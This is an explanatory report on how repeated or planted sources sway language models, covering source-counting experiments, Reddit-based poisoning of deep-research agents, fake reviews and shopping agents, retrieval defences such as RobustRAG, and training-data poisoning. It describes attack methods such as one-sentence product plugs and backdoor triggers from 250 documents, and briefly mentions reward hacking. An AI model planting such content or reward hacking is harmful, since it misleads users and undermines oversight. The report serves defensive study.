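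The same experiments show that a model can identify the more reliable source without using that information in its choices. Qwen3.5-27B identified the observer with the better track record 99% of the time, but its final choices changed by less than one point when the researchers swapped the two observers' records. GPT-6 Sol was equally good at identifying the better observer, and its choices changed by 100 points. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, which raised the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 point to 25.6. The effect rose to 64.4 points when they gave the model an organised list of those facts and a general principle for weighing evidence.

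Medical research offers a natural test, because one clinical trial often leads to several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim about a treatment, such as that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the main report of a trial that supported the claim. They then added either a later paper from the same trial or a report of a separate trial. The main model was GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort.

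When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from an independent trial, it was right in all 30 attempts, ten for each of three treatments. But when they asked it in separate conversations to assess the evidence as a whole, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It handled exact copies correctly, and in tests covering nine treatments, it treated repeated or missing additions as adding nothing all 45 times.

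A system that notices repeated text may still count two papers on the same trial as separate evidence because their titles, authors and wording differ. Planted posts from one operator can differ in the same ways, and they usually lack clues to their shared origin, such as the trial names in the papers.

For two further treatments, GPT-5.5 wrongly counted the second paper in four of five attempts. When instructed to group papers by trial, it stopped making this mistake and still gave credit to the trial that really was separate. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the mistake every time even with the instruction. Krishna and colleagues tested the basic error on only a handful of treatments, and repeated attempts at one question measure only how consistent a model is, so the results don't show how common the error would be across medicine.

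### Telling a model to count each source once

Instructing a good language model to count each source once can make it perform worse. Shao and colleagues showed this with 2,976 small puzzles that have exact answers, built from their statistical model of related reports, in which each report is right 65% of the time. Every puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issue three reports. Groups of puzzles differ in how strongly the errors of reports from the same source are correlated.

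The researchers used correlations of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, with 744 puzzles at each level. A correlation of 1 means the reports are copies, while 0 means they share only a source label, like three separate measurements made with the same kind of instrument. The researchers gave the model all of this information in the prompt, including the numbers, and asked for the probability that the answer was yes. Each model answered every puzzle both with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

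Suppose yes and no start out equally likely and all six reports say yes. If the reports' errors are unrelated, the probability of yes is 97.6%. A model that follows the instruction uses only two of the reports and arrives at 77.5%, which is correct if each source's reports are copies but far too low if their errors are unrelated.

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both reasoning at low effort, answered within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in almost every puzzle. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, which made them discard good evidence when the reports were independent. Their average squared error in those cases rose from almost zero to 0.044, or a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. When the reports were copies, the instruction made no difference because both models were already ignoring the copies.

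Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode turned off, gave too much weight to agreement at every level of correlation, treating three copies as about 2.9 independent reports. The instruction helped when correlation was high, reducing the model's squared error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were copies, but it raised the error from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent. Two older open-weight models also overcounted copies. Qwen2.5-32B treated three copies as about 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B as about 5.5.

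GPT-6 Luna, which did not reason, often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability given in the prompt. The instruction improved its answers slightly when the reports were independent, but the model rarely followed the instruction in puzzles where doing so would have changed the answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a related pattern in which the same outside evidence can help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

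This is consistent with the success of grouping papers by trial. GPT-5.5's task there was to identify independent corroboration, which a second paper from the same trial never provides. In the puzzles, a second report from the same source often contained new evidence about the answer, which is possible under the effective-number formula whenever the correlation is below 1.

Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which said that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting either too much or too little. The note did almost no harm to any of the four main models, raising squared error by at most 0.0002. But it helped less than the strict instruction where help was most needed. For Claude Haiku 5.5 with copied reports, the note reduced squared error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

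The two strongest models needed the numbers to do this well. In an exploratory test with 998 of the puzzles, the researchers described the correlation only in words. Claude Opus 5.5 then matched the exact probability in 319 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. With the numbers, both had matched it in all 998. A model can't be expected to match the exact probability without the figures, but someone reading forum comments doesn't have them either.

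Letting a model reason through a problem may also matter. In another exploratory test, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 375 of 998 puzzles exactly right, and telling it not to show any reasoning reduced that number to 75.

### Claims that others agree

Sometimes a model is given no reports, only a statement that most people or most experts agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested such statements, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy that the model could already answer correctly. For each question, they gave it three arguments for the same wrong answer, written by other language models, and had it answer immediately, without reasoning. They measured the effect by checking whether the model's internal activity had moved closer to the pattern for the wrong answer than to the pattern for the right one.

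With the three arguments alone, this happened on 36% of the questions. Adding one line to say that all three perspectives agreed raised the figure to 81%. Naming the models that had written the arguments made no further difference.

Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the increase mainly to the claim of consensus, but their comparison of closing lines points to a narrower conclusion, because only a claim that matched the number of arguments on the page did clearly better than a plain statement that the wrong answer was correct. After the same three arguments, the plain statement produced a figure of 70%, while "3 out of 3 sources" produced 82%. The figure was 68% for a statement that there was widespread agreement, 63% for one about the majority view, and 65% for "100 out of 100 sources".

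Without any arguments, claims of agreement moved the model less often than a plain assertion did. Stating that the wrong answer was correct moved it on 64% of the questions, compared with 36% for a claim of widespread agreement and 30% for a claim that three models agreed. For this model, much of the apparent influence of a claimed majority was the influence any confident statement would have. Mentioning a crowd added to that influence only when the model was also shown a crowd of the right size.

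A single dissenting model greatly reduced the effect. When four other models all argued for the wrong answer, they persuaded the model on 80% of the questions, but when one of the four argued for the right answer, the other three persuaded it on only 13%. Dissent helped less when the prompt presented the arguments as the model's own earlier replies, and the three wrong arguments then persuaded it on 60%. This could matter for systems in which several AI agents pass their answers to one another.

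The paper's title refers to the idea that RLHF makes models give way to pressure by rewarding them for agreeing with people. The researchers tested models from four families under three kinds of pressure, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the earlier version gave way at least as often as the later one. The tendency was therefore already present in models that had only learned to continue text, and later training sometimes reduced it.

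A warning in the prompt worked best against the form of pressure it described. An instruction to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said reduced the effect of the three named models from 76% to 11%, but it reduced the effect of an assertion with no sources only from 64% to 50%.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had models judge which of two answers was better, and added an invented statement that 85% of people preferred one of them. Most of the models favoured the supposedly popular answer. The models date from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to how often current judges would do the same.

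A genuine poll figure of 85% would be more useful to a judge predicting what people like than to one deciding which answer is correct. Either judge first needs some reason to think the poll took place.

A model judging a claim may also see agreement among other AI systems. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true social media posts so that they seemed to support rumours that none of the posts established. Five separate runs of a model read the posts and wrote reports. A judge model then read the posts and the reports, and accepted more than half of the rumours. The five reports had a common source, but the judge had also read the misleading posts, so the experiment does not show how much of its error came from the reports' agreement.

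## How easily can planted posts change what AI search tells people?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what each model read. An AI search system finds its own pages, and a deep-research agent may run dozens of searches to answer one question. Differently worded searches on one topic often return the same few pages, and anyone can add text to some of them. So an attacker may be able to plant posts where the agent is likely to read them, even without knowing exactly what it will search for.

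### Many searches, few pages

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured this overlap with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch restaurants and how to cancel a Comcast internet contract. They put the questions to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three deep-research agents whose code is public. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of it for each agent.

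The researchers called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic. Every agent retrieved recurring user-generated pages for at least 10 of the 11 topics. STORM retrieved 48 of them for the questions about cancelling Comcast. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so text added to one of those pages could reach users of both.

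For commercial agents, the researchers could see only which pages the finished reports cited. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research, which cited one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's service 19 times. OpenAI Deep Research cited only three user-generated pages among 748 citations. It looks much less exposed, although an agent can be influenced by a page it reads but doesn't cite.

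### What one added sentence can do

The researchers then simulated an attack by intercepting search results on their way to the three public agents and adding about 13 words promoting an invented business or product. In the basic version, they altered only the user-generated page that came up most often for each topic. They did not attack the commercial agents because they could not intercept those agents' searches and did not change anything on the live web.

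| Agent | Runs in which the altered page reached the agent | Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | Reports naming it when the page reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The success rate of 38–51% in the paper's abstract is from the last column. Someone who planted such a sentence would care more about the middle column, where the rate is 22–37%. Altering three pages instead of one raised that rate to 33–46%.

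In one run, the added sentence recommended a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report listed it among real restaurants and described it as "highly recommended", which sounds like general opinion, though the agent had read only one recommendation. Earlier experiments found that repeating a claim makes models favour it, but here a single comment was enough, so a marketer may not need to fake many posts to make something look popular.

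Zhang said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. Schuster and colleagues found that models do prefer government agencies when two sources conflict. Both can be true, because there is usually no government source that conflicts with a Reddit comment about a restaurant.

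The added text still affected reports when the pages were longer. When the agents read entire Reddit threads, the researchers added about 130 words at the end, which made up at most 4% of everything retrieved. The invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

The results also depended on the subject. When the altered page reached the agent, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treated unknown cryptocurrencies as less credible. The percentages are rough because there were only about 16 questions per topic.

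It is hard to say how well these rates would apply to real campaigns. The researchers put their text at the end of the page, the least favourable position, so a better-placed comment might have more effect. But they assumed that the comment would survive moderation and stay in the search index, without measuring how often that happens. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. A newer model might be more cautious about a business that only one commenter mentions, though the comment itself wouldn't show that the business didn't exist.

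The researchers also tested questions about medical supplements, where a bad recommendation could hurt someone. They took 460 questions that people had asked on Reddit, mostly about substances that US regulators have not approved, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The altered text reached the agent for 99 questions, and the compound appeared in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. In the main experiment, altered pages had hardly ever come up for the two supplement topics. The difference may be because a question adapted from a Reddit post is more likely to lead a search engine back to Reddit.

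### Three defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. The agent did not search for replacements, so it read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The average score a language model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

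The paper concludes that blocking harms quality, but a drop of 0.04 is too small to support so strong a claim. The researchers argue that the grader mainly rewards good writing and would not detect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about brunch, where the user mostly wants to hear from other diners. For a question about whether a supplement is safe, blocking may be worthwhile even though it removes the Reddit threads. Blocking also misses other sites that the public can edit.

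Filtering the inputs would keep honest comments if it worked. A common filter measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and removes text that scores unusually high. It catches the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. Here the altered snippets scored slightly lower than genuine ones, so the filter would have discarded real comments and kept the planted text. Removing low-scoring text instead would not help much. Given one altered snippet and one genuine snippet, the best of three such measures would identify the altered one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

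A developer could instead have a language model check each snippet for signs of manipulation. The researchers calculated that checking only snippets from user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking all snippets would add 33–61%. They give no figure for how many planted snippets this would catch. It might catch few because, as Zhang's comment to 404 Media suggests, a planted restaurant tip looks like any other, and a moderator can't forbid people to recommend restaurants.

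The last option is to check the finished report for anything odd. The researchers compared each manipulated report with the same agent's report on the same question without the added text. The two were more alike than unmanipulated reports on different questions within the topic, which shows that the added text changes little else in a report. This is a weak test of detection, because two reports on one question ought to be more alike than reports on two different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been more informative. A company running such an agent also has no clean copy to compare with, since it doesn't know which pages someone has altered.

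### Companies on Reddit

Marketers were already trying this outside the laboratory. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these treatments were posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up the material, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. One moderator later told 404 Media about a user who had asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. Once the thread had comments, the user added a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had started the thread and used bots to write some of the comments.

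Moderators who act on such suspicions risk punishing honest members, and some of the covert promoters are real people paid for their posts, as PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* notes. The r/biohackers ban also stopped honest people from starting discussions about peptides.

Some marketers have described their own campaigns. Otterly.AI, a company that tracks how often AI systems mention brands, spent 60 days running four Reddit communities with artificial engagement. Tousseyn (2026) recounts in *Reddit GEO in 2026* that AI systems cited the communities 474 times before Reddit removed all of them, including 240 posts, for content manipulation. Otterly had published a study describing its method, so a quieter campaign might have lasted longer. Another marketer told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within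 a day of their creation. Reddit had since removed some of those posts, and she planned to keep adding new ones. Both marketers sell services in this business, so they have reason to make it sound effective. A citation also doesn't show that the post changed the answer.

These cases show that companies try to influence chatbots through Reddit and that chatbots sometimes cite the results, but they don't show how common this is. The available statistics give only a partial answer. In July 2026 Reddit reported that its systems were catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cancelling nearly two million fake votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026). These figures cover all spam, not just posts aimed at chatbots, and exclude anything Reddit missed.

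Social Media Today took the figures as a sign of a significant increase in fake activity, but The Star reported that Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than to a meaningful rise in spam. Either more spam or better detection would raise the number of posts caught, so that number can't show which explanation is right. Reddit also said users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but The Star gives this as a change from a year earlier and Engadget as a change from the previous three months.

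Vijeh's count of knife recommendations is much smaller but easier to interpret. He picked out the 49 accounts, 5% of the regular commenters, that most persistently named the same brand. In threads where people asked what to buy, these accounts wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 brand mentions, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. Enthusiasts could account for all of the roughly 50 extra mentions. Vijeh also found a company selling Reddit comments at $9.99 each or $699.99 for a hundred, which shows that covert promotion is cheap but not how many people buy it.

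Reddit now labels accounts that use automation in permitted ways, and it asks suspicious accounts to verify that a human runs them. But it also lets users hide their posting histories, and moderators told PPC Land that bot farms take advantage of this. In May 2026, Google extended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to AI CERTs.

ChatGPT may have changed the most. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit's share of the pages cited by ChatGPT's search feature fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026, based on data from the tracking firm Promptwatch. The firm thought the obvious explanation was a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but it could not rule out a fault in its own data. Over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in its AI Mode. If OpenAI did reduce its reliance on Reddit,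 it gave up honest comments along with planted ones, which is roughly the trade that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Reviews, ratings and shopping agents

On a shopping site, the apparent consensus usually appears as an average rating and a review count, such as 4.6 stars from 2,300 customers. Fake reviews change both figures, and they have the most effect on products with few real reviews. Ten fake five-star reviews raise the average of a product with ten genuine reviews from 4.0 to 4.5 and double its review count. The same ten would raise the average of a product with a thousand reviews from 4.0 to only 4.01.

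Shopping agents, which compare products and buy one for the user, respond to both ratings and review counts. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a page of eight products in a mock online shop and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts, positions and labels. All three models favoured products with higher ratings and more reviews, though by differing amounts. They also favoured products labelled "Overall Pick" and avoided those labelled "Sponsored". Agents with these preferences give sellers a reason to disguise advertising as popularity.

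The researchers' statistical model uses the logarithm of the review count, so going from 10 reviews to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If this assumption is roughly right, a new product gains far more from each fake review than an established one does.

Agents don't always act on small differences in ratings. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Fake reviews that raise a rating slightly could therefore change what one agent buys without affecting another.

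A shop can also claim that a product is popular. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models each chose between two similar products. In some trials, they added a message to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that more than 50,000 customers had bought it. Other messages mentioned experts, scarcity or discounts. They also had 30 people make 50 choices each. On average, a higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and the messages changed their choices by 9.9 points. The largest effects on the models, across ratings, prices, messages and product order, were more than 90 points.

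Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more biased than people, but part of the gap may only reflect the agents' consistency. An agent that always buys the higher-rated of two similar products will show a very large effect even if it uses the rating only to break ties, which is a sensible rule when the user has stated no preferences. The messages about popularity are more worrying because a seller can write them without having sold anything.

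Shops also use language models to summarize reviews in a short paragraph. Such a summary can present planted praise as customers' opinion, as the chatbot did with the knife comments. It also leaves out details that might make a careful reader suspicious, such as a dozen similar reviews posted in one week.

Removing fake reviews before an AI system reads them would solve the problem, but *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders': Fake Product Reviews are Indistinguishable to Humans and Machines* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell them from real ones, and that nobody knows how much online reviewing is fraudulent. The law therefore focuses on what businesses do. The FTC's 2024 rule targets the businesses behind fake reviews and doesn't make a website liable merely for hosting what its users post. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further.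 Since April 2025, it has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and those that conceal a payment. The duty extends to information derived from reviews, which seems to include star averages and AI-written summaries. The regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A shop could meet this standard and still show an AI agent many fake reviews, because reasonable steps won't catch fakes that nobody can recognise.

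### Answering from each page separately

Another kind of defence limits how much any page can affect the answer, without trying to decide which pages are fake. Normally a model reads all the retrieved pages together, so a single page can affect how it interprets the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, keeps them apart:

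1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups that have no passage in common. A group may contain just one passage.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others.
3. The system combines the answers. In one version, it counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops keywords with too little support, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. Another version combines the model's next-word probabilities across the groups as it writes.

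A simple vote shows how this can produce a guarantee. Suppose each page gets one vote, *a* pages support the right answer, and *b* pages support the most popular wrong one. An attacker who can replace *k* pages does the most damage by switching *k* votes from the right answer to that wrong one. The right answer still wins if *a* − *k* is greater than *b* + *k*, meaning its original lead is more than 2*k*. With seven right votes, one wrong vote and two pages that don't answer the question, the lead is six. Replacing two pages leaves the right answer ahead by five to three, and replacing three produces a tie.

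The result doesn't depend on what the replaced pages contain, so the attacker gains nothing from clever wording or knowing how the system works. Xiang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee of minimum answer quality, but only for some of their test questions. When honest pages favor the right answer by only a narrow margin, a guarantee may not be possible.

The protection disappears when planted pages are in the majority, because the vote then favours the planted answer. It can disappear sooner if honest opinion is divided. Five of the twelve comments the shopper's chatbot read about knives were planted. If the seven honest commenters had each recommended a different knife, the five planted votes would have won. The guarantee also holds only up to a certain number of bad pages, and one dishonest person can write many.

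Voting can make answers worse even when nobody is cheating. A rule that drops anything mentioned on only one page would probably have kept the fictional Mexican restaurant out of the report, but it would also drop a real restaurant that only one commenter had discovered. A model that reads each page alone may also miss answers that depend on combining facts from different pages.

Later systems try to recover some of what separation loses. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several overlapping sets of three texts from the eight that the search returns, then combines the results. The chance that a random set of three contains no planted text falls from 62.5% when one of the eight is planted to 36% with two and 7% with four. These are not success rates, because a set that includes a planted text may still produce the right answer. In the paper's standard test, 20% of the eight texts were planted, rounded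 down to one.

AstuteRAG compares search results with information from the model's training. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), the model first writes down relevant information from its training, then checks where the retrieved pages agree or conflict with it. This could help even when most of the pages are planted, if the training covered the subject. It offers little protection for questions about a restaurant that opened last month, and none if someone also planted the claim in the training text.

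## What does planted agreement do when it enters training data?

A search system can drop a planted page as soon as someone reports it. Planted training text is harder to remove, because the trained model holds no separate copy to delete, only parameters that the text helped to set.

### From frequency to belief

Suppose 100 web pages give the year in which a small town's bridge opened, and 80 of them say 1931 while 20 say 1932. On each page, the training procedure penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the year that appears there. If the model gives 1931 a probability of p and 1932 the rest, its average penalty is

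−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text. An actor who adds 180 pages saying 1932 raises the best value for that year from 20% to 71%. The formula has no term for authorship.

Real training is less mechanical because the surrounding text also carries information, sometimes including bylines, site names and style. False statements also tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict, so a model can use one false statement as evidence that the next is false too. But this clue doesn't identify who wrote the text, and it would be absent if a fake persona were accurate about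 everything else.

Whether the false statements agree with one another also seems to matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the figure was 48.8%, so the correct solution had no advantage.

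A campaign repeats the same mistake, whereas honest people often make different ones. This difference is only loosely parallel to the one between consistent and random errors in training data. Smaller models didn't favour the truth even over random errors, and the truth kept a small advantage over one consistent rule that got only a single step of each calculation wrong.

### Triggers, facts and opinions

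Planted text can affect a model in at least three ways. It can install a hidden trigger, a string of characters that makes an otherwise normal model behave abnormally. It can change what the model states as fact, such as the year a bridge opened. It can also shift the model's opinions, such as which of two car brands it favours. People who plant synthetic consensus want to change facts and opinions, but the best-known result concerns triggers.

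That result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The paper reports training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 such documents, but none did with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

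A likely reason is that the trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so adding clean text did not counteract what the model had learned from the planted text, whereas a false claim about a well-known subject appears alongside many true ones that contradict it. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of triggers and did not check whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

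On factual questions, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) found in *Layer of Truth* that models gave false answers more often as the share of false claims in the added training data rose. They took finished models with up to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on statements about 52 subjects, such as what hockey players hit. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time, and when 90% or more were false, they gave it over 55% of the time. At 50%, they gave it only 27–33% of the time, presumably because they had learned the truth in their original training.

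Every run had the same length, so a larger share also meant more false statements, and the result doesn't show that share matters more than count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a broader harm, the loss of general accuracy in predicting clean text, and found that it grew as a power of the poisoned share. They also compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so count and share again rose together.

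An experiment on opinions allows a rough comparison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short comments that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of several sizes from scratch on about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on clean text. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes and shares.

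| Parameters | Planted share of text | Planted tokens | Change after first training | Change after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

The middle two rows have nearly the same number of planted tokens and a similar effect after the first training, although the planted share differs tenfold. The rows with equal shares have quite different effects. For these opinions, the number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share of the corpus. However, the larger model may also learn more from each comment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tokens.

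The planted share of text about a particular question may be a more useful measure than the planted share of the whole corpus. A few thousand comments could easily be most of what the web contains about a new supplement, though they would be a tiny part of what it contains about Boeing. If so, doubling the size of the corpus does little to protect against planted comments about the supplement unless the new text discusses it.

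The last column is more reassuring because training the models on clean examples of how an assistant should answer removed most of the effect in the larger one. But developers can't always rely on this step, since an actor may also have poisoned the ratings they use in later training.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. Of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of putting a comment in the training set. At that rate, planting 250 documents, the number for a gibberish trigger, would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. The third row of the table corresponds to roughly 5,700 short comments, which would take about four million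 random pages, or about 140,000 if the actor chose only pages with comment sections and every one accepted the post.

### How deep does a planted belief go?

A model might repeat a planted claim when asked about it directly and ignore it everywhere else. Safety researchers have studied whether this happens because they sometimes want to give a model a false belief for a test. Their usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of varied articles, textbook passages and posts that all take a claim for granted, and another model trains on them. These documents closely resemble synthetic consensus because one author is behind many apparent sources.

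Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers tested for depth in several ways:

- They set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
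- They challenged the model by having another model argue against the claim over four turns, or by warning it that its recent training contained something false.
- They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a true statement or a false one.

Plausible claims passed most of these tests. The model used them in its work and defended them in argument, and standard probes classified them as true. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, held up less well. Stricter probes distinguished most implanted claims from real knowledge, though not the most plausible ones.

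The model usually adopted the claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. More varied documents made little difference to its answers to direct questions but strongly affected whether it applied the claim elsewhere. Changing the people and institutions named in the documents made almost no difference, although models do favour official sources when a prompt names them.

Generating 40,000 documents cost only $16 to $80 per claim, but getting them into a web-scale training set would be much harder. Slocum and colleagues mixed their documents with only an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained an already finished model on the mixture, so the planted text came at the end of its training.

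Later work has found limits to this depth. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on a thousand statements per country that named the wrong capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight options. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements. Short, repetitive statements may have produced a shallower belief than the varied documents in the other experiment, although the models and tests also differed.

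Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model can keep repeating a misleading story after it stops repeating the details. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action over fire offences of all kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of a short additional round of training. When asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, the model mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Models kept describing arrests even after they stopped giving the inflated number, so a developer who checked only the number could wrongly conclude that the misinformation was gone.

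*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found another limit. It trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers hoped that believing this would keep the model from misbehaving in other ways once it learned to reward hack, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

A planted claim is harder for users to check when a model learned it in training than when it came from a search, because it arrives without a source to inspect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model false facts in its prompt. When the model went along with one, it almost always said where the fact came from. Models trained on documents about a fact presented it as their own knowledge and held to it more firmly when a user objected.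 They also became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

### The Pravda network

The main real-world case is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, whose sites seem aimed more at crawlers than at human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had about 150 sites by March 2025 and mostly republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. That month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The Decoder describes the test, in which NewsGuard put 15 false stories from the network to ten chatbots.

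NewsGuard measured what the chatbots said, which doesn't show where they got the claims. A chatbot that searches the web could have read them minutes before answering. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* nevertheless presents the finding as evidence about training data.

A study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found much less repetition. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation (University of Technology Sydney, 2025). *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, a 2025 Al Jazeera article by the same researchers, adds that 8% of the answers referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them. These references were concentrated on subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. The researchers blame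 such gaps, known as data voids, and argue that if the network had shaped the models, references to it would appear across all kinds of answers.

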